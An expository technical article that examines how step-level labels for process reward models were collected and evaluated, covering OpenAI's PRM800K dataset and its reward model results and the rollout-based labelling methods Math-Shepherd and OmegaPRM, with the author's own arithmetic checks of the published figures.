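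The screening test was a coarse filter. It had 30 questions and required 75% agreement with the gold labels, which were the researchers' own verdicts. If each question counts once, a candidate needed 23 matches to pass. Someone who would agree with the researchers only 70% of the time in the long run had about a 28% chance of passing by luck. The researchers therefore kept checking reviewers after they passed. In every round of collection, they set aside some solutions for quality control, gave these to all the reviewers and compared the reviewers' labels with the gold labels.

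The stopping rule makes some reviewer mistakes more harmful than others. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a sound step, the review ends and the dataset gets no labels for the rest of the solution. If a reviewer overlooks an error, the review continues, and the dataset gets a false "correct" label, followed by labels for steps that may depend on the error. Confusing Great with Okay does no harm if the trainer later merges the two labels. A single agreement rate gives all three mistakes the same weight.

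The group collected 1,085,590 labels and trained on about 800,000 of them, covering 75,000 solutions. It left out the quality-control labels and the labels from tasks that a reviewer couldn't complete. Reviewers could end a task by reporting a broken problem, or give up because it was taking too long or the instructions were unclear. Leaving out unfinished tasks makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it probably also means the model trains on fewer of the solutions that reviewers found hardest to judge.

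### Active selection

OpenAI chose solutions that its current PRM was likely to misjudge, because a random sample of GPT-4's solutions would have contained many that were easy to judge. The aim was for the PRM to learn something new from each expensive label. In each round of the second phase, the group sampled solutions, scored them with its best PRM so far and showed reviewers the highest-scoring ones whose final answers were wrong, which Lightman called "convincing" wrong answers. It then retrained the PRM on the new labels before the next round.

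OpenAI could afford only one large collection of human labels, so nobody could use human labels to test whether actively choosing solutions for review worked. The group later ran a small-scale test in which the finished large PRM supplied the labels instead of people. Lightman reported that actively chosen data was about 2.6 times as efficient as randomly chosen data, so 100,000 selected labels would train a model about as well as 260,000 random ones. The test used only one round of selection, whereas the real collection used many. It also assumed that the large PRM could stand in for human reviewers on solutions chosen because a smaller PRM had misjudged them, but the large PRM might make some of the same mistakes.

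Selection left only 13.2% of the second-phase solutions with a correct final answer. OpenAI had included some of these on purpose, and others got through because its automatic grader sometimes rejected correct answers. In most tasks, therefore, the reviewer was looking for a mistake that certainly existed. Someone in that position may be quicker to reject a doubtful step than someone who doesn't know whether the solution is sound. OpenAI's method offers no way to measure this effect, because reviewers saw the correct answer in every task.

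Selection also removed most of the cases in which human review is most useful. A solution with bad reasoning and a right answer, like the one about Tyrion's face masks, could enter the pool of wrong-answer solutions only if the grader mistakenly marked its answer wrong. DeepMind's data had the same gap. PRM800K contains many plausible mistakes that lead to a wrong answer but few that don't, so a model trained on it has to generalize from the first kind to the second.

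The dataset doesn't show how often GPT-4 made errors, or which errors were typical, because the selection depended on the weaknesses of a series of PRMs. It overrepresents mistakes that a PRM rated as plausible at the time, and it contains fewer of the crude mistakes that a PRM would easily detect. The selection was also relative. In the sample record, the solution to the problem about $20!$ came from a late round, and the PRM had given it a score of only about 0.011. If the group picked it in the usual way, no other wrong solution available for that problem scored higher.

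### The cost of human step review

The 278 seconds in the sample record give a sense of scale, though this is only one task and the average could be quite different. At that rate, reviewing all 75,000 solutions would have taken about 5,800 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. Scaling by labels gives a higher figure, because the average solution in the training data has almost eleven labels and this one has seven. At about 40 seconds a label, 800,000 labels would take about 8,800 hours, and all 1,085,590, including those the group later left out, would take about 12,000 hours.

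This is a lot of skilled time, but not an impossible amount for a company. Lightman pointed out that the cost rises in proportion to the number of labels, and qualified people become scarcer as the problems get harder. He said that checking solutions at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad would require people who can work at that level, and that they would be expensive and hard to find. Proofs would add to the difficulty because each one needs a reader who can follow it, although Lightman counted it as an advantage of step review that it doesn't need a final answer that a program can check.

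In 2023, a language model seemed an unlikely substitute for human reviewers. Lightman said that when his group showed a base model an obvious mathematical error, it would often respond that the step was correct. He regarded the use of model-made labels as an open question. Within two years, other researchers were using language models as reviewers, some with instructions copied from OpenAI.

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to label steps GOOD, OK or BAD under rules that closely follow OpenAI's. The prompt required the model to mark a step BAD if verifying it took extensive effort, and included the correct answer, as OpenAI's interface had for human reviewers. The group used the labels to train a PRM for subjects beyond mathematics, such as law and biology.

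To check the labels, the group judged 90 solutions by hand. It agreed with the model on 83% of the 30 that the model had passed and on 70% of the 60 in which the model had found an error. When the group removed the definitions and the correct answer from the prompt, agreement on the first set dropped to 7%, or two of the 30. The weaker prompt must have led the model to find errors in almost all of the solutions that people had judged sound. Because the test removed both things at once, it can't show which mattered more, but it suggests that a model's judgments of steps depend heavily on having definitions and the correct answer. PRM800K's reviewers had both.

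### How accurate are the labels?

Later researchers have treated PRM800K as a reference for human judgement, and the Qwen team compared automatic labels with its human ones. Nobody seems to have systematically audited its errors. Ecosyste.ms' *openai/prm800k issues and pull requests* lists two questions about label quality that users posted on the dataset's GitHub page, "Incorrect trainning data?" and "Question about the correctness of step-level rating", both closed after three comments each.

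The one published figure for PRM800K's accuracy comes from Zeng and colleagues, who write that it is estimated to be about 80%. They cite only a GitHub discussion, and elsewhere in the same paper they call the dataset high-quality and expert-labelled. The figure deserves little weight, and even if it were right, its meaning would depend on the unit.

The group compares it with its own estimate that about 75% of its solutions have correct labels, so the 80% should also be a share of solutions. The average solution in PRM800K has about 10.7 labels. If errors were independent, the accuracy $p$ of a single label would satisfy

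$$p^{10.7} = 0.80, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx 0.98.$$

Reviewers would then have been wrong on about one step in fifty. If the 80% instead referred to single steps, only $0.80^{10.7} \approx 9\%$ of solutions would have no wrong label, and the dataset would be a poor record of human judgement. These estimates assume independent errors, which is unlikely because a confusing solution can produce several at once. Even so, the two readings differ so much that the figure is of little use without knowing whether it refers to steps or solutions.

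The difference matters because wrong labels can badly harm a PRM. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly flipped step labels in PRM800K, varying both the chance of each flip and the share of solutions affected. PRMs that output a score directly, like OpenAI's, were highly sensitive to this noise, while PRMs that write out a check of the step before giving a verdict were more robust. Because the flips were random, the experiment doesn't show how much harm comes from mistakes that reviewers make consistently, such as rejecting correct steps that take too long to verify.

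## OpenAI's reward model trained on PRM800K

PRM800K contains human reviewers' verdicts on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Lightman and colleagues trained a PRM on those verdicts and found that it picked correct solutions to new problems more often than an ORM trained on sixteen times as many solutions. They did not report how often the PRM's step verdicts matched a human reviewer's. The evidence that it preserves human judgments of each step is therefore indirect, or comes from later work with smaller models.

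### Training on the labels

The PRM began as the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). OpenAI then trained it on MathMix, a collection of about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, and after that on the step labels. After the last token of each step, the model predicts whether the reviewer labeled the step positive, neutral or negative. The step's score is the probability of a positive label, plus the probability of a neutral label if neutral counts as correct. For example, if the model gives a step a 60% chance of being positive, 30% neutral and 10% negative, the step scores 0.90 when neutral counts as correct and 0.60 when it counts as wrong.

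OpenAI trained the PRM on labels only up to the first wrong step, where most reviews had stopped. This simplified the comparison with outcome supervision, because the step labels then added only the location of the first mistake.

The competing ORM was trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions to each of 12,000 problems, or about 1.2 million solutions. Training it on the PRM800K solutions alone would not have worked well, because nearly all of them reach wrong answers. Adding randomly sampled solutions to the PRM800K ones did not improve the ORM. The main experiment therefore compares the best PRM and the best ORM the group could build, which were trained on different data.

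### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

Lightman and colleagues tested both models on 500 MATH problems kept out of training. In the conference version of the paper, they report that the PRM's top choice among 1,860 solutions to each problem had the right final answer on 78.2% of the problems, against 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for a majority vote. If the two reward models had been tested on separate sets of 500 problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.7 points, so the 5.8-point gap is unlikely to be luck. Using the same problems for both probably makes the comparison more precise than that.

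The PRM led at every value of N, and its lead grew as N rose. A larger sample is more likely to contain a correct solution, but also a wrong one that the reward model overrates, and one such solution is enough to make the final answer wrong. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM did slightly worse as N increased, because the larger samples included wrong solutions that it overrated. The PRM did not decline on the same solutions, which is good evidence that training on step labels made it less likely to overrate wrong solutions.

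On the other 109 problems, the solution the PRM chose had a wrong answer. Either none of the 1,860 solutions was right, or the PRM scored a wrong solution above a right one. Only the second is an error by the PRM, and the headline percentages do not separate the two.

Lightman and colleagues also tried four ways of turning step probabilities into a score for the whole solution:

| | Product of step scores | Minimum step score |
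|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as correct | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as wrong | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The largest difference is four problems out of 500, so the choice hardly matters for getting correct answers. But the small difference also suggests that best-of-N may not show whether the PRM judges steps as a reviewer would. In the sample record about $20!$, every step that the reviewer accepted was neutral, so a PRM that matched the reviewer perfectly would approve all of those steps if neutral counts as positive and reject all of them if it counts as negative. Best-of-N scores these two standards almost equally because it depends only on which solution ranks first.

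*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) found that every evaluation method tested had more trouble identifying wrong steps than wrong solutions. A method can therefore be good at choosing solutions but worse at judging the steps inside them.

### Exam questions

Some MATH problems are discussed online and may have been in GPT-4's training data. To check whether the result depended on this, the group also tested the models on exams released after OpenAI had compiled that data. The questions came from Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and from two American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) contests. Each reward model chose among 100 solutions per question.

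| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The paper's text lists 224 questions, but the counts in its table add up to 234. The larger number fits the results, since weighting each exam by its listed count reproduces the overall scores for the PRM and the majority vote. For the ORM, the same calculation gives 63.5% instead of the reported 63.8%. The ORM's chemistry score of 68.9% may be a copying error, because it is identical to the calculus score above it and no whole number of correct answers out of 60 gives that percentage. A chemistry score of 70.0% would give the reported overall score, and the ranking is the same either way.

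The ORM's small overall lead over majority voting came entirely from the AMC questions. On all three AP exams, it did worse than taking the most common answer. The PRM beat majority voting on every exam, including chemistry and physics, although reviewers had labelled only solutions to mathematics problems. Its lead over the ORM was smallest, about three questions out of 84, on the AMC questions, which were the most like its training problems.

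### The large model as a labeller

The large-scale comparison could not show whether the PRM performed better because of its step labels or because it was trained on different solutions. To keep the solutions the same, the group used the large PRM to label the training data for much smaller models, pretrained with about 200 times less computing power.

A small generator produced between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. If OpenAI used all 12,000 training problems, the largest dataset had about 2.4 million solutions. One reviewer spent 278 seconds on the sample record. At that rate, people would have needed about 185,000 hours to label the largest dataset.

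The group trained three series of small reward models on the same solutions, changing only the labels. The table shows the labels each series would get for two flawed solutions, assuming the large PRM finds the error in both. The first, the face-mask solution from DeepMind's experiment, has a nonsensical second line but the right answer. The second has a mistake at step 6 and a wrong answer.

| Source of the label | Face-mask solution | Slip at step 6 |
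|---|---|---|
| Large PRM, step by step | Step 1 correct, step 2 wrong | Steps 1–5 correct, step 6 wrong |
| Large PRM, whole solution | Wrong | Wrong |
| Final-answer check | Correct | Wrong |

Comparing the first two rows isolates the value of knowing where the error is, and comparing the last two isolates the harm done when bad reasoning is marked correct because its final answer is right. Step labels gave better best-of-500 results than both alternatives at every dataset size, and the large PRM's verdicts on whole solutions made noticeably better training labels than the final-answer check. Lightman and colleagues regard the middle row as the fairer version of outcome supervision, because MATH has an unusual number of solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, but they leave readers to decide. The label in that row is a step-by-step review reduced to a single verdict,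 so it is a generous version of outcome supervision that someone without a PRM could not easily produce.

The curves may also explain the tie that Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found on grade-school problems. A small amount of step supervision and a large amount of outcome supervision give similar results, and the advantage of step labels appears when the amounts of both grow. The DeepMind team had step labels for only 1,560 solutions.

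OpenAI used the same setup to measure the 2.6-fold gain in data efficiency from active selection. It trained a small selector model on one solution per problem, then used the model to score 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions chosen for labelling, 80% were the wrong-answer solutions that the selector rated highest, and 20% were the highest-rated of the rest, whatever their answers. The estimate compares the slopes of lines fitted to the results with and without selection. The result for the largest actively selected dataset fell slightly below its fitted line.

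OpenAI also tried retraining the selector between rounds, as it had when collecting PRM800K. The process was unstable for reasons the researchers could not diagnose, and the resulting models were no better than those from a single round of selection.

### The 20% threshold

Lightman and colleagues call the 20% threshold, which they chose to offset the large PRM's slight bias towards approving steps, arbitrary.

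A slight bias alone would not justify a threshold as low as 20%. If a model's probabilities are accurate, a threshold of 50% gives the fewest mistakes. A threshold of 20% would do so only if reviewers rejected half of the steps that the model gave a 20% chance of being wrong. Unless the bias was that large, the labeller rejected steps that were more likely right than wrong, so it must have marked some sound steps as wrong.

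Those false alarms would do more damage to whole-solution labels than to step labels. Suppose the labeller wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently of one another. A sound solution of sixteen steps then has a 28% chance of at least one false alarm. A single false alarm makes the entire solution "wrong" under whole-solution labelling, whereas step labelling still gives correct labels to the steps before it. Some of the advantage of step labels in the small-scale experiment could therefore come from the labeller's mistakes, which the group did not measure.

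The labeller also had to judge solutions from an unfamiliar source. Every human label in PRM800K concerns a solution from the large generator, but the small models trained on solutions from a small one. This may be a problem, since *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that PRMs tend to overestimate the chance of success when a weaker model writes the solutions. The chance of success is not the same as the correctness of a step, but the error is in the same direction as the bias that OpenAI noticed.

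A much smaller model trained on PRM800K, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, was also lenient. *GenPRM* (2025) reports that it accepted 90.1% of sound solutions to MATH problems but found the first error in only 48.0% of flawed ones.

### Whether the large model can stand in for people

Lightman and colleagues list among their main contributions that a large reward model "can reliably approximate human supervision for smaller reward models". This claim could be tested directly by comparing the large PRM's step verdicts with human labels it had not seen in training, or by comparing a small model trained on human labels with one trained on the large PRM's labels. The paper reports neither test. All of its quantitative results for reward models are best-of-N scores, which depend on final answers.

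OpenAI could have run the first test on its quality-control solutions, 10 to 20 from each round, whose labels it had left out of training. It did not publish a comparison of the PRM's predictions with the researchers' own labels on these solutions. The researchers must have had some evidence about the PRM's calibration, since they describe its bias, but they give no figures.

The evidence for the claim is indirect. Step supervision outperformed outcome supervision in the small models, as it had in the large ones. A program checked the small models' chosen answers against the key, so the test did not depend on the large PRM's labels. If those labels had been mostly noise, the small models would not have learned to choose well from them. The labels therefore contain useful information about correctness, but they could still differ from a reviewer's verdicts on many steps.

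Lightman and colleagues compare their approach with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), earlier OpenAI work that also used a large reward model to label data for smaller ones. That study defined the output of a model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and examined what happened when smaller models imitated it, so it did not matter whether the large model agreed with people. Agreement does matter for PRM800K, because Lightman and colleagues used the small-scale results to draw conclusions about human supervision.

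*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), a paper from another group, later reported the missing comparison on smaller models. It tested 7-billion-parameter models on human step labels from the PRM800K test set, using equal numbers of correct and wrong steps so that guessing would score 50%. A PRM matched the human label on 80.4% of steps and an ORM on 64.3%. (The published table calls both models ORMs, but the text makes clear that the higher score belongs to the PRM.) Step labels therefore made the model judge steps much more like a reviewer, though it still disagreed with the reviewers on about one step in five. OpenAI's PRM started from GPT-4, a far stronger model, so it may have agreed with reviewers more often.

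The order reversed when the same researchers tested how well the models judged whether whole solutions had the right answer. The ORM was right 71.7% of the time and the PRM 63.5%. A third model, trained on both kinds of label, scored 79.8% on steps and 74.4% on outcomes. The reversal does not contradict OpenAI's result, because deciding whether a solution is right is a different task from ranking solutions to the same problem. But it shows that a model can agree with reviewers more often than another and still be worse at predicting whether answers are right, so OpenAI's 78.2% does not measure how closely its model matches reviewers' judgments. The researchers caution that a model that judges steps better is not necessarily more useful for generating solutions.

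*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found PRM800K largely ineffective for Google's PaLM 2 models. Even best-of-N selection easily exploited a PRM trained on the dataset, so solutions could score highly without being correct. The researchers suspected the cause was the difference between GPT-4's solutions and PaLM 2's, and switched to labels from rollouts of their own models. If that explanation is right, the PRM learned to recognise good and bad steps as GPT-4 writes them, and less of the reviewers' judgement carried over to another model's writing.

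### Mistakes the model accepted

Lightman and colleagues published four solutions in which the large PRM missed an error, and two of them show how. In the first, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and then Bob moves a random ball from his bag to Alice's. The problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents.

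The solution correctly gives 30 possible outcomes, since Alice has five choices and Bob has six. Because the two must exchange balls of the same colour and there are five colours, it then counts five favourable outcomes and gives the answer $5/30 = 1/6$. But after Alice's move, Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour she gave him, and he can return either one. There are therefore ten favourable outcomes, and the probability is $10/30 = 1/3$.

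The PRM missed an inconsistency between two steps. The solution counted individual balls to get the 30 possible outcomes, but counted colours to get the five favourable ones. "Five colours, so five ways" sounds right unless the reader remembers the sixth ball in Bob's bag. A reviewer, who could see that the correct answer was $1/3$, would have had a strong hint to look for something counted once instead of twice.

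The second example is a slip in algebra. Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12, and the solution has to find a nonzero $x$ for which

$$\frac{16+4x}{12} = \frac{16+x}{12-x}.$$

The solution correctly reaches $-16x + 48x - 4x^2 = 12x$. The left side simplifies to $32x - 4x^2$, but the solution writes $-4x^2 + 20x = 12x$, which subtracts $12x$ from the left side only. In the next step, it subtracts $12x$ again and gets $x = 2$, when the correct answer is 5. Substituting $x = 2$ into the original equation would have exposed the error, since the left side is 2 and the right side is 1.8. The PRM does not do any separate calculation before scoring, so it had to detect in one reading that $-16 + 48$ is not 20.

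The other two errors are also failures to check a claim against an earlier part of the solution. In one, the solution lists the terms of a sequence, with the eleventh equal to the first, but then gives the period as twelve instead of ten. A careful reader would catch this by looking back a few lines.

All four solutions have wrong final answers, so checking against an answer key would also have caught them. Lightman and colleagues show no case in which the PRM accepted a faulty step that led to a correct answer. They mention one milder lapse, in which the PRM accepted a strange justification at step 8 of a solution but caught the error that followed at step 9.

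### The claim that step supervision costs no performance

An alignment tax is the performance that developers lose by choosing a safer method. Lightman and colleagues argue that step supervision is safer than outcome supervision because it rewards reasoning that people have approved, rather than a result that a model might reach by bad means. Since their PRM also chose more correct answers, they conclude that step supervision has a negative alignment tax. In the announcement on OpenAI's website, Lightman and six colleagues add the qualification "at least in the math domain". Lightman and colleagues write in both texts that nobody yet knew how far the result would generalise.

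Step supervision gave better results, but the comparison leaves out what OpenAI paid for the step labels.

Later work supports the result in mathematics but less so in other subjects. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* repeats the comparison with PRM800K, using the same base models for the PRMs and ORMs. The PRM again chose better solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. The two performed about equally across 14 subjects that included law and health. A language model labelled the steps in those subjects, so the tie may reflect worse labels as well as a smaller benefit from judging steps.

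The same researchers also trained reward models that write out a check of the solution before giving a verdict. For these models, outcome labels did slightly better than step labels even in mathematics. One possible reason is that such a model can find the faulty step itself, so a label showing where it is adds less. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* suggests that whether a model learns to do this from outcome labels alone depends on the starting model. After training on outcomes alone, a model already practised in step-by-step checking became better at finding wrong steps, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly improved at judging answers but later became worse at finding wrong steps.

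OpenAI also left the generator unchanged, so its result is about choosing solutions, not training a model to write them. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports training a generator with process rewards on data-analysis tasks. That generator reached 78.73% accuracy on one benchmark and 64.84% on another, ahead of a generator trained only on outcomes, which stopped improving after about 200 training steps. This supports OpenAI's claim in a different field. But a generator in training can exploit its reward model's mistakes, as *VeriGate* (2026) also warns, and best-of-N on a fixed generator cannot show how often a generator in training would earn credit for errors like the miscounted balls.

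## Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM: step labels from rollouts

PRM800K took OpenAI thousands of hours of skilled work, and it was less useful to researchers who tried it on other companies' models. A less labor-intensive source of step labels would let each group label its own generator's solutions. In *Math-Shepherd*, Peiyi Wang, Zhihong Shao and colleagues replaced the human reviewer with a language model and an answer key. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind made this approach more efficient with a search procedure called OmegaPRM. Both groups reported that their PRM chose correct answers more often than one trained on PRM800K.

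### Labelling a step by finishing the solution

To label step $t$, a program keeps the problem and the first $t$ steps, discards the rest, and has a language model called the completer finish the solution. The completer does this $N$ times with some randomness, so the endings, called rollouts, differ. The program then compares each final answer with the answer key. If $K$ of the $N$ answers are correct, the soft label is $K/N$. The hard label is 1 if at least one answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Three correct answers out of eight give a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1.

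Let $v_t$ be the probability that a single rollout from step $t$ reaches the correct answer. The soft label estimates $v_t$, and the hard label equals 1 with probability

$$1 - (1 - v_t)^N.$$

Neither depends directly on whether step $t$ is true. The quantity $v_t$ is the value of the partial solution, and it depends on the completer as well as the step, since a stronger completer will usually succeed more often from the same point. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* notes that some researchers call models that predict value "process reward models", although that paper reserves the name for models that judge steps.

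In the face-mask solution from DeepMind's experiment, the second line reads "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day". A completer continuing from there would probably multiply six by two, as the original solution did, and answer 12. Nearly every rollout would then reach the correct answer, so the line would get a favorable label of either kind, even though a reviewer would reject it.

If the completer and the generator are the same model, an outcome label is a rollout label with $N = 1$, because the solution's original ending is one random ending. The ORM in DeepMind's experiment learned from one ending per partial solution, while Math-Shepherd's PRM learned from eight. Rollout labelling is therefore a more precise form of outcome supervision, applied at every step.

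Luo and colleagues defend the hard label by arguing that, in logical reasoning, a partial solution should count as correct if any rollout from it succeeds. That would be reasonable if the completer deduced every line strictly from earlier ones, since a false line would then seldom lead to the right answer. But a language model can ignore or correct a false line. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, show a completer reaching the right answer from a solution with an obvious error in its sixth step. They also ran rollouts from 1,000 human-labelled steps in PRM800K, and some steps that reviewers had marked wrong still led to at least one correct answer.

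### Repaired errors and hard problems

If a step is wrong but each rollout has a 10% chance of repairing it, all eight rollouts fail with probability $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$, so the wrong step gets a hard label of "correct" 57% of the time. If a step is right, perhaps one that only restates the question, but the problem is so hard for the completer that each rollout succeeds with probability 0.05, all eight fail with probability $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$. The right step then gets a hard label of "wrong" 66% of the time.

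Running more rollouts makes one of these mistakes rarer and the other more common:

| Rollouts per step | Wrong step labelled correct (repair chance 0.1) | Right step labelled wrong (success chance 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% |
| 4 | 34% | 81% |
| 8 | 57% | 66% |
| 16 | 81% | 44% |
| 32 | 97% | 19% |

With eight rollouts, the hard label is more likely to be 1 than 0 once the completer's chance of success exceeds about 8%. The threshold is 16% with four rollouts and 2% with 32. A hard label thus tests whether the completer's chance of success exceeds a low threshold that depends on $N$, whereas a reviewer's standard for a correct step does not depend on $N$.

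Soft labels remove the threshold but still measure a step's value, not its correctness. In these two examples, the soft label averages 0.10 for the wrong step and 0.05 for the right one, so a PRM that learned these averages would score the wrong step higher.

Eight rollouts also give only a rough estimate of value. If the true value is 0.5, they will produce at most two successes or at least six in 29% of cases. A model trained to match the observed ratio exactly may fit this sampling noise, so *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* argues for training on the count of successes out of $N$.

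Both kinds of mistake occur in practice. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) used four completers to run eight rollouts from every step of solutions in which people had marked the first error. They also had each completer attempt every problem 16 times to measure how often it could solve the problem unaided. When the rollout labels put the first error too early, the problem was usually one that the completer seldom solved. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a strong mathematical model, labels that put the error too late occurred mostly on problems it could usually solve, which is consistent with the model repairing the errors. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, the late labels were spread more evenly.

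### Math-Shepherd's check against people

Math-Shepherd compares its labels with human labels on 160 hand-marked steps from GSM8K solutions. Hard labels from four rollouts agreed with the human labels on 86% of the steps, but agreement fell with more rollouts. The paper attributes this to extra rollouts that happened to reach the correct answer from a wrong step, and the calculations above show why that would happen. On grade-school problems a good completer usually succeeds from a sound step, so extra rollouts correct few mistaken rejections and mostly add mistaken approvals.

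The completer's ability mattered too. Larger completers, and completers with better training data, gave labels closer to the human ones.

With a sample of 160 steps, the 86% agreement rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, even if the steps are independent. The rate also needs a baseline, because if 80% of the steps were sound, for example, a program that approved every step would agree with people 80% of the time.

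The 86% figure also does not apply to the labels used to train Math-Shepherd's PRM. Math-Shepherd ran eight rollouts per step for its training data, even though agreement had declined beyond four in its own test. The completer was LLemma-7B, an open mathematical model with 7 billion parameters, although larger completers had done better. About 270,000 of the 440,000 labelled solutions were for MATH problems, which are much harder than the GSM8K problems in the check.

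A later test on harder material found much lower agreement. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from eight rollouts with the human labels in the PRM800K test set. Across seven completers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, agreement ranged from 61% to 67%. Larger completers did not do better. The 32-billion-parameter one agreed with reviewers on 63.1% of steps, while a math model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed on 66.5%.

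That seems to contradict Math-Shepherd's finding that larger completers make better labels. The two tests may have involved different kinds of labeling mistakes. A weak completer mislabels many sound steps because it fails to finish the solution correctly, and a stronger model fixes those labels. A strong completer may make most of its mistakes by repairing errors, and a stronger one would only make more of them. PRM800K's steps are also a hard test, because OpenAI deliberately collected wrong solutions that looked convincing. Xie and colleagues draw the more basic conclusion that a rollout label always depends on which model finishes the solution, although a step's correctness should not.

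### Choosing answers and training a generator

Labelling Math-Shepherd's training solutions, which mostly have about five steps, took roughly 18 million rollouts and no human review. Math-Shepherd used hard labels for convenience, having found little difference between PRMs trained on hard and soft labels. Its PRM did well on the usual test, which scores final answers. The PRM chose among 256 solutions to each test problem. With solutions from DeepSeek-67B, an open model with 67 billion parameters, its choice was correct on 93.3% of GSM8K problems and 47.0% of MATH problems. An ORM scored 92.6% and 45.3%, and majority voting scored 88.2% and 45.4%.

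On GSM8K, most of the gain over voting came from using a reward model of either kind, since the ORM scored within a point of the PRM. On MATH, the ORM did no better than voting, and the rollout labels added about a point and a half. Similarly, in earlier results from DeepMind and OpenAI, step supervision helped little on easy problems and more on hard ones.

Math-Shepherd also used its PRM to train generators with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the generator a little at a time. The generator received a reward after each step instead of only at the end. The accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model already trained on worked solutions, rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, answering each problem once. The same training with ORM rewards reached 81.8% and 31.3%. OpenAI had tested its PRM only on a fixed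 generator, so these results were new evidence that step scores could also improve the model that writes the solutions.

Before that training, the PRM had been better than majority voting at choosing among the generator's MATH solutions. Afterward, the PRM's choices were correct on 41.1% of problems, compared with 42.3% for voting. The gap is too small to prove that voting was better, but the PRM had lost its lead. Shao and colleagues suggest that the original PRM was no longer good enough to supervise the improved generator.

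This has two possible causes. The mistakes that survived training would tend to be those the PRM can't detect, and the generator's new solutions were less like the labelled ones. A human reviewer would face the same new solutions but could still check each line on its merits.

### Finding the first error by halving

Rollouts cost less than human reviewers, but they still take compute. At 8 rollouts per step, checking every step of a 16-step solution takes $16 \times 8 = 128$ rollouts. Luo and colleagues reduced this number by looking only for the first error, which was all that OpenAI's PRM had needed.

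OmegaPRM takes a solution with a wrong answer and runs eight rollouts from its midpoint. If any of them succeeds, the program treats the first half as correct and looks for the error in the second half. If all eight fail, it looks in the first half. It then halves the remaining part again. Suppose the first error in a 16-step solution is at step 5:

| Check | Rollouts start after | Result if the labels are right | The error must be in |
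|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 8 | All fail | Steps 1–8 |
| 2 | Step 4 | At least one succeeds | Steps 5–8 |
| 3 | Step 6 | All fail | Steps 5–6 |
| 4 | Step 5 | All fail | Step 5 |

Four checks of eight rollouts each take 32 rollouts, a quarter of the number brute force needs. In general, the number of rollouts grows with the logarithm of the solution's length.

The search works only if the completer never repairs an error and never fails all eight attempts from a correct partial solution. The paper calls this an assumption of "no false positives or negatives". After a single misleading check, the search continues in the wrong half of the solution and cannot return to the other half.

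The risk grows when the search checks several points after the error. Suppose at least one rollout always succeeds from any point before the error, and each rollout from any point after it has a 0.1 probability of repairing the error. Checking every step in order would identify step 5 if all eight rollouts from that step failed, which happens 43% of the time. The halving search needs all eight to fail after each of steps 8, 6 and 5, which has a probability of $0.43^3 \approx 8\%$. Otherwise, it places the error too late and marks the wrong steps before that point as correct.

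The search probably does better on real solutions, because a mistake becomes harder to repair once later steps build on it. If the repair chance fell from 10% after step 5 to 5% after step 6 and 1% after step 8, the search would find the right step about 26% of the time. That is still well below 43%, so part of the reduction in rollouts comes from accepting lower accuracy.

In practice, halving saves less when the alternative is checking steps in order and also stopping at the first error. Sun and colleagues labelled the same 800 wrong solutions with both methods. Going in order took 4,204 checks, while halving took 2,620, or 38% fewer, and generated 45% fewer tokens. Their solutions averaged only ten steps, and checking in order often reaches the error early.

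Luo and colleagues tried to reduce both kinds of label error by removing questions that were too hard or too easy for the completer. They ran 32 rollouts from each of the 12,000 training questions and dropped any question whose rollouts were all wrong or all correct. This filter is loose. A question that the completer solves only 5% of the time still has an 81% chance of staying in the dataset, because it needs only one correct answer in 32 attempts. A question that the completer solves 95% of the time has the same chance of staying.

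OmegaPRM also differs from human review in what it treats as a step. It cuts each solution into about 16 pieces of similar length, and any run of consecutive tokens can be a piece. The group reasons that the line breaks used by earlier methods often split solutions incoherently anyway, so a PRM may not need meaningful steps. Rollouts can still estimate a success rate for a piece that ends halfway through an equation, but a human reviewer would have nothing complete to judge.

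### Reusing rollouts in a tree

OmegaPRM keeps the rollouts from its binary search in a tree for each question instead of discarding them after counting the correct answers. The root is the question, each other node is a partial solution, and each branch adds a piece of reasoning. A failed rollout from any node is a new wrong solution, and the program can search it for its own first error.

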